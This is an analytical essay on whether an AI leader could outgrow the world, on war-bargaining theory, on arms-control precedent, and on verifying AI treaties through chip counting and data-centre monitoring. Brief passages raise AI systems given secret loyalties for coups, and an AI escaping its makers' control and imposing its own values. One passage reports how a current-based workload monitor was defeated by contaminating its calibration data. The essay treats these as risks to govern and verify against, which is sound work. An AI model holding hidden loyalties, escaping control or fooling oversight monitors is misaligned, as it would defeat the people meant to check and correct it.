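Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend on how people measure it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months for Chinese models that anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. He pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

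Other estimates compare performance. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. These percentages can't easily be converted into months.

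The leading laboratory has a smaller lead over its nearest American rival than over China, as long as that rival is also ahead of every Chinese developer. So a single company probably leads by a few months at most. If output doubled every year, a lead of four to nine months would make the leader's output only 1.3 to 1.7 times its rival's. Under the formula above, at 0.05 years from T, the same lead would make it about 8 to 16 times as large. A lead of a few months could therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast growth becomes.

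Today's gap between American and Chinese developers may also understate the lead an American developer could gain. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They think distillation may have a particularly large effect and could be relatively easy to fix. If so, an American leader would lengthen its lead by closing off these channels.

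### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for a country pulling away from the rest. Assadi says it took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and from the political margins to a leading diplomatic and military position. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from about 15% to, say, 95%. He adds that several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. The two-week column in the table shows that such a short lead would matter little until growth became extremely fast.

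Davidson uses a smaller figure for Britain, an eightfold rise in its share. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3. If its output grew eightfold relative to the others, the ratio would become 8 to 3, and the American share would be about 72%. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from a fifth to two-thirds.

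Reaching Assadi's 95% would take a much bigger jump than Britain made. When Britain went from 1% to 15% of world output, its output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%, but getting from 15% to 95% would take a gain of more than 100-fold. So the British case makes it plausible that one country could produce most of the world's output, but gives less support to near-total dominance. Even at its height, Britain could not stop other countries from industrialising.

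Having a majority of world output could itself be important because of trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. Davidson argues that if the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading partners, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc with more than half of world output could refuse to trade with the others and still outgrow them. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

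No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and if the United States were cut off from trade, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making them. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader still has more than half of the world's remaining output, and if economies can double in a year or even a week, the leader soon recovers. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

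If 51 of 100 equal parties can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that worry about this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks the worry is weaker for a bloc with a shared ideology, or for a single country whose government can stop its regions from breaking away. Without a shared ideology or such a government, the winners would still compete with one another after outgrowing the rest.

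### Copying, theft and the speed of research

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The Chinese developers of DeepSeek-R1 adopted and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model. It also seems unrealistic to keep a robot or a chip out of foreign hands long enough to stop anyone from taking it apart.

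Trade would make it even harder for one country to get far enough ahead. American AI companies would have plenty of digital labour to sell, but most of the world's factories, machines and human workers are in other countries. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in an existing German factory, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks such an effort is possible, most likely by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries, but he is unsure whether it would be strong enough.

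A rival could close a gap faster through theft than through trade. If it stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, it could catch up almost at once, provided it had the skill and the chips to run and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level withstands a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at about level two or three.

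They also question how much of an advantage a single advance would give. The leader might dominate competitors that still had today's AI, but not competitors that were only one step behind. If AI progress came in numbered levels, dominance might require reaching level 30 while rivals were at level 15. The need for such a large lead seems more likely if military strength continues to depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, because a better AI would still need time to build them.

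In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter replied that leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace, so stolen knowledge would soon be out of date if AIs had sped up the leader's research enormously. The commenter thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years at the old pace. However, a thief who took the latest model's weights might gain much of those five years at once.

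In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) modelled whether a leader's advantage would compound faster than a follower could copy it. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and hardware shortages work against the leader. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and ran thousands of simulations over 20 years, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

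The two blocs tended back toward parity in about 20% of the model's runs, however long the head start was. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. Longer head starts made these extreme gaps more common.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's quantities, so they aren't probabilities of what will happen. One quantity determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or widens by itself. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed a lead that widens by itself. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% made this assumption. The model therefore suggests that most of the danger comes from AI that improves AI faster than rivals can copy it, but it doesn't show whether that will happen.

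Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong campaign to deny the leader chips, infrastructure and other means of scaling up prevented a 100-fold gap in about 93% of cases where the lead in AI quality was not self-reinforcing, but in only about 12% of cases where it was. The online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded through imitation and diminishing returns. Those leads were not self-reinforcing in this way, so they may be a poor guide to AI that speeds up its own development.

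### Companies, small projects and coups

A single project starts much further behind than a country. A project with a budget of $1 billion would have less to spend than the world's armed forces even after a 1,000-fold rise in productivity. After a 10,000-fold rise, it would still produce only a tenth of the world's output of about $100 trillion. If dominance means outproducing everyone else, a small project would need an enormous gain before its rivals noticed and responded.

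However, a leading actor may not have to outproduce everyone. Controlling the main armed forces, or the resources that all further growth depends on, could be enough to stop rivals from expanding. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, though they were also helped by local allies, hostages and diseases to which the Spanish had some immunity. An AI project could likewise set existing powers against one another. But it would depend on data centres and staff that a government could seize long before the project controlled an army.

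A sudden change in which resources matter most would help a small project get ahead. If the ability to do AI research quickly went from a minor resource to the most valuable one, a company with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth might gain most of the world's power. Investors and governments would have time to react if the change were slow or widely expected.

Davidson thinks a company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world, but he finds it surprisingly plausible that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have a few months or years to overtake the rest of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and doubled this every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine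 months. Davidson originally thought such fast doubling unlikely because he expected each doubling to take about a year soon after AGI. He later considered it more likely, because the company might already have gone through a rapid series of software improvements.

A small group might prefer to take over a state that already has an army and an economy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. One reason is that leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them instead of relying on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people might have sole access to AI that surpasses top experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking.

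A coup in one country would leave foreign powers free to grow. But it could remove the main obstacle to the leading country outgrowing the rest of the world, because a group in full control there could ban the sales that spread its technology. A democratic government would find such a ban much harder to impose, since it would make its own citizens poorer and shut out friendly countries. After a coup, the plotters would also govern by their own values, whatever the country's political culture had been.

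### Nuclear weapons

A power that produces most of the world's output may be unable to give orders to a much poorer one. Assadi notes that a coalition with 5% of world output and nuclear weapons might have considerable leverage over a coalition with the other 95%. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

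Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries by non-nuclear means, such as a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly could prevent that retaliation too. AI might help a state achieve this by finding submarines in the open ocean, locating mobile missile launchers, or building an effective missile defence. The United States spent heavily on such a defence during the Cold War, through the Strategic Defense Initiative, but failed to build one.

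Subnuclear dominance might be enough to end some kinds of competition. A government that would risk nuclear war to prevent an invasion might not risk it over a mining claim on an asteroid, so a dominant power could perhaps keep its rivals out of space. It would have much more trouble limiting their growth at home or inspecting their data centres. If most future growth depends on resources beyond the Earth, control of space could matter more than control of any rival's territory. The weaker powers would have good reason to resist before that control was complete.

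### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who expect a state to gain a decisive advantage can act before it does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect others to disable its project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with espionage. It might then use insiders to tamper with training data, or hackers to degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten other targets.

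A leader could try to protect its data centres by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger, and an enemy could sabotage the site during construction. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already vulnerable to each other, and for this reason they criticise proposals for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

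The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But neither attack took place, and China and the Soviet Union both built large arsenals. The Stuxnet cyberattack did damage Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran was a much weaker adversary than the United States or China.

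*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes what deterrence by sabotage would require. Each side would need clear red lines that the other could monitor, the ability to carry out an attack, and a credible will to do so. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another. A huge training run might be fairly easy to disrupt, but gradual improvements in algorithms would probably be harder to see, and a government might not prepare its attack in time.

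Fear of an accident would give rivals another reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country or company gains a decisive advantage from AI it can't control, and that a very rapid series of improvements makes losing control more likely. This weakens the case for racing, but it doesn't guarantee that competition would continue. An AI that escaped its makers' control might defeat every human power, end the selection of values among them, and impose its own values.

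If sabotage does deter everyone, it prevents a victory but leaves several powers in competition. Hendrycks and colleagues want these powers to keep strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI. Powers whose values helped them grow could still gain ground slowly, as long as they didn't cross a red line. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that states make themselves resilient enough to withstand a rival's early lead. This would reduce the pressure to race but leave the competitors in place.

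Constant sabotage would leave everyone involved worse off. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where each can cooperate or sabotage the other's progress. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging, so both end up poorer than if they had cooperated.

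## What would rival powers have to agree on?

A treaty that only kept the peace would not stop selection. Suppose two powers start with equal resources and never attack each other, but one grows at 8% a year and the other at 5%, both compounding continuously. After 50 years the faster power has e^(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5, times as much as the slower one, which is about 82% of the total. If their growth rates differ because of what they value, a promise not to fight would not close the gap. Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that a country could even come to dominate the world by outgrowing others, without breaking any international norm.

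To halt the selection of values, a settlement would have to cap growth, fix how the powers divide new resources, or ban the practices that give one of them an advantage.

A cap is simple but sacrifices a lot of growth. If both powers hold to 5% a year, they stay equal, but the faster one ends the 50 years with about 12 times its starting resources instead of 55 times. Both would do better if the faster power grew at 8% and then handed over enough to equalise the totals, which would leave each with about 33 times what it started with. But just before the transfer, the faster power would be 4.5 times as large as its partner, and it would have to give up almost two-fifths of its resources to keep a promise it made 50 years earlier.

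An agreement on new resources could make a cap unnecessary. Almost all of the solar system's resources lie beyond the Earth, so two powers that divided those equally would end up nearly equal even if one owned 82% of the Earth. But the division would have to last until both could use their halves, and the stronger power might be able to take everything before then.

A ban on practices works only if the powers know which practices produce the advantage. Assadi mentions two cases in which many countries restricted the same thing without a world government: the campaign against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. Neither CFCs nor cloning determined which countries rose and which declined. Powers would give up much more by agreeing to limit the copying of AI workers or the fraction of income they reinvest.

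### Why rivals might prefer a deal

Rivals have a strong reason to bargain, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this observation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argues that an explanation of a war must show both why it was worth the losses to the side that started it and why the two sides didn't avoid those losses by agreeing on terms beforehand.

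Suppose two powers dispute something worth 100 points. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each side 10 points. The stronger power can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting, and the weaker can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the stronger power between 50 and 70 points is therefore better for both than war. More generally, if p is the stronger power's chance of victory, a is its cost of war and b is its rival's cost, all as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range for the stronger power's share runs from

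p − a to p + b

Each side's losses from war are measured as a share of the prize, so the range of acceptable bargains shrinks as the prize grows. If the prize became ten times as valuable and the war did the same damage, each side's loss would fall from 10 points to 1, and the range would shrink from 20 points to 2. A bargain would still be possible, but a small disagreement could prevent it. This could be a serious problem for powers that think they are dividing up the whole future.

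Fearon's argument shows that some deal is better than war for both sides, but not that the faster-growing power would do better with a limit on growth than with peace without one. In the example of 8% and 5% growth, that power can expect 82% of the total by waiting, so it has little reason to accept a permanent half unless waiting is dangerous. The slower power can make waiting dangerous by threatening war or sabotage while it is still strong. Fearon notes that a rising state may then want to limit its own strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid an attack. European governments once had a similar practice, which they called compensation. They expected a state that gained territory to allow its rivals matching gains, and sometimes it did.

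### Hidden strength and indivisible prizes

If two powers disagree about who would win a war, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are dividing 100 points, the winner of a war would take them all, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. If the stronger power puts its chance of winning at 80% and the weaker puts its own at 50%, the stronger will want at least 70 points and the weaker at least 40, for a total of 110.

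Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, each side must know something the other doesn't and have a reason to keep it secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan's leaders understood the balance of forces much better than Russia's did. They might have got good terms by convincing the Russians of Japan's strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Powers with advanced AI could face the same difficulty, since a cyberweapon that relies on an unknown flaw may stop working once its owner demonstrates it.

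Secrets probably explain only some wars. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own side's chances of winning because an opponent stood firm. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that uncertainty is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for the outbreak of the Second World War. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made him growing concessions. As its leaders learned more, they became more certain that they were unwilling to concede enough to satisfy him.

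Other disputes seem to allow only one winner. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and powers might also see control of a single superintelligent AI as indivisible. Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or take turns. Lotteries are another option, and Mafia families have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts.

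Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. If the prize is worth 100 points to each power and each would lose 10 points by fighting, a lottery that gave the stronger power a 60% chance of the prize would be worth 60 points to it and 40 to its rival, while a war with the same odds would be worth 50 and 30. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

### Promises that a rising power can't make

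Powell's lottery faces a commitment problem. In such a problem, both sides prefer an agreement to war, but the agreement fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. The same problem threatens any settlement between a growing power and a declining one. The growing power can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and its rival must then give in or fight on worse terms. So the rival may attack now. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This fear is extreme for a power that expects its values to end up with a tiny share of the future.

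In Powell's model, the declining power prefers war now if

(δp₂ − p₁)(1 − d) > d

Here p₁ is the growing power's chance of winning a war today, p₂ is its chance after the balance has shifted, and d is the fraction of the resources that a war would permanently destroy. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both powers give to benefits that begin when the shift comes. It is close to 1 if the shift is near or the powers are very patient. The condition then becomes

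Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the growing power's chance of victory. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the declining power prefers to fight when the shift is larger than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, so a sufficiently destructive war protects the growing power from attack.

Slow growth makes war less attractive because the growing power has years in which to offer its rival very good terms. If each side's chance of victory equals its share of resources, the power growing at 8% will have an 82% chance of defeating the one growing at 5% after 50 years. If both discount the future by 3% a year, that chance is worth only 18% today, less than the faster power's current 50% chance. The left side of the condition is negative for this date and every other. The slower power therefore prefers peace if the faster one offers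 it good enough terms.

Rapid AI growth leaves much less time for such payments. Under the formula for accelerating growth used earlier, a leader with a six-month head start goes from 60% of the two powers' combined output to 92% in less than a year. Discounting at 3% a year barely changes the 92% figure. If each power's chance of victory is again proportional to its output, the follower prefers war now even if the war would destroy a fifth of all resources.

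The problem is worse if the powers are patient. If the powers in the slower example did not discount the future at all, the 32-point shift over 50 years would also be enough to make such a war attractive. Fearon's version of the condition treats the damage from war as a single loss, which matters less as the powers give more weight to later periods, so for very patient states almost any shift is enough. A power that cared mainly about the distant future might see a war that ruined cities but left the solar system intact as a single loss.

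Both versions assume that leaders calculate carefully and that nobody can enforce a promise. History gives them some support. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army and what Russia would do with it in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

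A settlement may also have to transfer sources of power, such as chip factories or launch sites. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the refusal led to war. Powell finds that a single transfer is sure to cause war only if it greatly changes the odds of victory. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the change must be at least 25 percentage points. This suggests handing over such assets in small steps.

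Even a bargain that benefits both countries might not suit the people in charge. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction chooses war because fighting makes it more likely to stay in power. War leaves less to divide, but the faction expects a large enough share to come out ahead.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Peace is also expensive if each side has to keep arming to preserve it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not attack, but his worry shows why rivals might want to limit their weapons as well as promise not to use them.

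Five naval powers tried this after the First World War. The text of their agreement, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" as one of its aims. They signed it in Washington in February 1922 and set these limits on the total tonnage of each fleet's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

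| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the capital ship tonnage of the three largest navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed not to start any new capital ships for ten years. They listed by name the ships that each navy could keep and specified how to dispose of the others, for example by sinking or scrapping them. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the Pacific. Each government had to tell the others when it started building a replacement ship, and none could acquire a ship over the size limit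 from abroad.

The U.S. Navy records that the treaty's limits led most of the signatories to scrap large numbers of battleships. But the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Each of these ships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could have as many as it could afford. The powers spent much of the 1920s competing to build cruisers.

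A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to these ships. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, President Hoover estimated that naval arms control saved the United States $1 billion, while naval officers in all three leading countries were outraged. Japan then demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and both countries refused. Its delegates walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

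The U.S. Naval Institute says that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they could beat Japan in any arms race. If they were right, Japan left a treaty that had given it a larger fleet relative to theirs than open competition would have. A power may reject a fixed share even if it would get less by competing, especially if the agreement marks it as permanently inferior.

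The treaty is only a partial precedent for a settlement that halts selection. It fixed each power's share of certain warships but did not limit the growth of the economies that built them, so a government could comply fully and still become better able to win the next arms race. An AI treaty that limited only chips would have a similar gap, because the powers could keep competing through better algorithms or more robots.

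### Which values leave room for a bargain

In Fearon's example, each point is equally valuable, so half of the resources are worth half as much as all of them. Many values don't work like this. A power that wants comfortable lives for a fixed population is satiable, meaning it gets most of what it wants from a modest share. By contrast, a power that wants total victory may place little value on half of the resources.

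Suppose that a satiable power values a share x of the resources at √x, so that a quarter of the resources gives it half of the maximum value. Suppose that an all-or-nothing power values the same share at x², so that half of the resources gives it only a quarter of the maximum. With the same odds as before, and with war costing each side a tenth of the maximum value, the results are:

| Values of both powers | Least the stronger will accept | Least the weaker will accept | Range for the stronger power's share |
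|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable (√x) | 25% | 9% | 25% to 91% |
| Proportional (x) | 50% | 30% | 50% to 70% |
| All-or-nothing (x²) | 71% | 55% | None |

One power with all-or-nothing values can be enough to prevent a division. If only the stronger power has such values, it wants at least 71%, and a weaker power with proportional values will concede at most 70%. Powell's lottery would still be better for both than war, but the loser would get nothing and so would have a strong reason to fight after the draw.

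Fearon thinks few leaders have had such a taste for gambling, though Hitler may have been an exception. The Allies made Hitler no serious offers and from January 1943 demanded unconditional surrender. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon says this was largely because they did not believe any deal with him would be enforceable. He warns against applying this explanation to every long conflict, because many end in negotiated settlements. A power with growth-maximising values would accept limits on its expansion only if refusing them put that expansion at greater risk.

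Powers with different values can sometimes do much better by trading than by dividing everything in proportion to their strength. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines moral trade, in which people with different moral views exchange things so that each considers the world improved. In one example, most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a minority of utilitarians want to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

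Trades like this don't have to preserve anyone's share of resources. A satiable power could let its rival expand almost without limit in exchange for a small territory that it was sure to keep. Its share would shrink toward zero, as in Bostrom's second sense of being outcompeted, but it would have chosen this and would lose little of what it valued. What happened in the rest of the universe would then depend on the rival's values.

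Two views can also be compatible when the same resources can satisfy both. People who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with a great deal of both. How similar two views look is a poor guide to whether they are compatible in this way. Two groups that both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

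MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from compromise between views that are linear in resources, so that twice the resources are always twice as good, and that give the distant future as much weight as the present. If each view favors a different, very specific use of a galaxy, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than it could get from its own share. Few people hold such views now, but more might if AI helped them reflect on their values or if they became rich enough to have satisfied their other wants. The same bargaining procedure could therefore satisfy many people if used early but disappoint them if used after they had become enormously wealthy.

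### Threats

Threats could undo the gains from moral trade. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Whether or not he gave them to her, Bob would probably think the world was worse than if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, he could refuse and be no worse off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value of the future. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce. Using a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could then do enough harm to outweigh a great deal of good. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with scruples could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, since they may be less willing to make them.

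Rival powers would need to agree on a rule against extortion as well as limits on growth. Two powers might agree to equal growth and equal shares of space, but if one was willing to threaten what the other cared about, resources would keep moving toward the power making threats because of its values. That would be a new form of selection. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Any bargain depends on what each side expects if the talks fail, so a power that was good at making that outcome terrible for others would give up one of its main advantages by agreeing to such a system.

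## Could such an agreement be verified and enforced?

Rival powers are unlikely to limit their own growth for long unless they can check that the others are doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back its AI development while a rival secretly continues may end up at a strategic disadvantage. A treaty therefore needs something inspectors can count, a way to detect cheating, and a penalty that still deters a power after it has grown stronger. Most of the technical research so far is about what to count and how to detect cheating, with much less about penalties.

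### Counting chips

Nearly every technical proposal relies on counting AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the amount of computation can be measured and roughly indicates what a model can do. Chip production is also very concentrated. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

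Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest with further work, but about a million chips might still be missing.

A limit on chips also does little to prevent the development of better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no technique that could find every cluster of that size. But researchers also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large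 one.

Governments could also monitor the researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them matter, and guesses that a legal ban would cut the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This would help less once AI systems did most of the research, because they are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts.

### Inspecting known data centres

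One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks on chip use inside registered data centres, probably with a mix of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices built into the chips. Such checks have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals without a government inspector on site. Scher adds that the United States has kept resident inspectors at all its nuclear power plants since 1978.

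Counting the chips in a known building is fairly simple, because each can carry a unique identifier. Inspectors could then compare the electricity those chips should use with what the building draws, a check that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls power accounting. A large difference would suggest undeclared chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because an operator can hide a forbidden job, such as training a new model, among permitted ones, such as answering users' questions.

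*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether electric current could reveal a forbidden job. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a small model or trained it. A program learned the patterns of current produced by permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An earlier detector, which had learned from examples of training, caught only 43% of the training when it was disguised in a way the detector had not encountered before.

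The method failed when the operator cheated during the set-up. The program set its alarm level using about half an hour of recordings of permitted work. Slipping a minute and a half of training into those recordings was enough to stop it detecting one form of hidden training, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. The test also used only one chip, and Kimpson did not test the program against an operator who adapted the disguises to it.

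Other devices would monitor the whole site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that both sides could check it later. The design is still schematic, and it would be no use at a site that inspectors don't know about.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement based on chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.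 Inspectors can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner conceals it.

Four draft agreements would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. A site with 1,000 chips would pass the lowest in a month.

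Inspectors would have to rely on people where sensors and satellites fail. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an agreement, and three of them are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These three need little or no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

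The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a determined state can keep a violation secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

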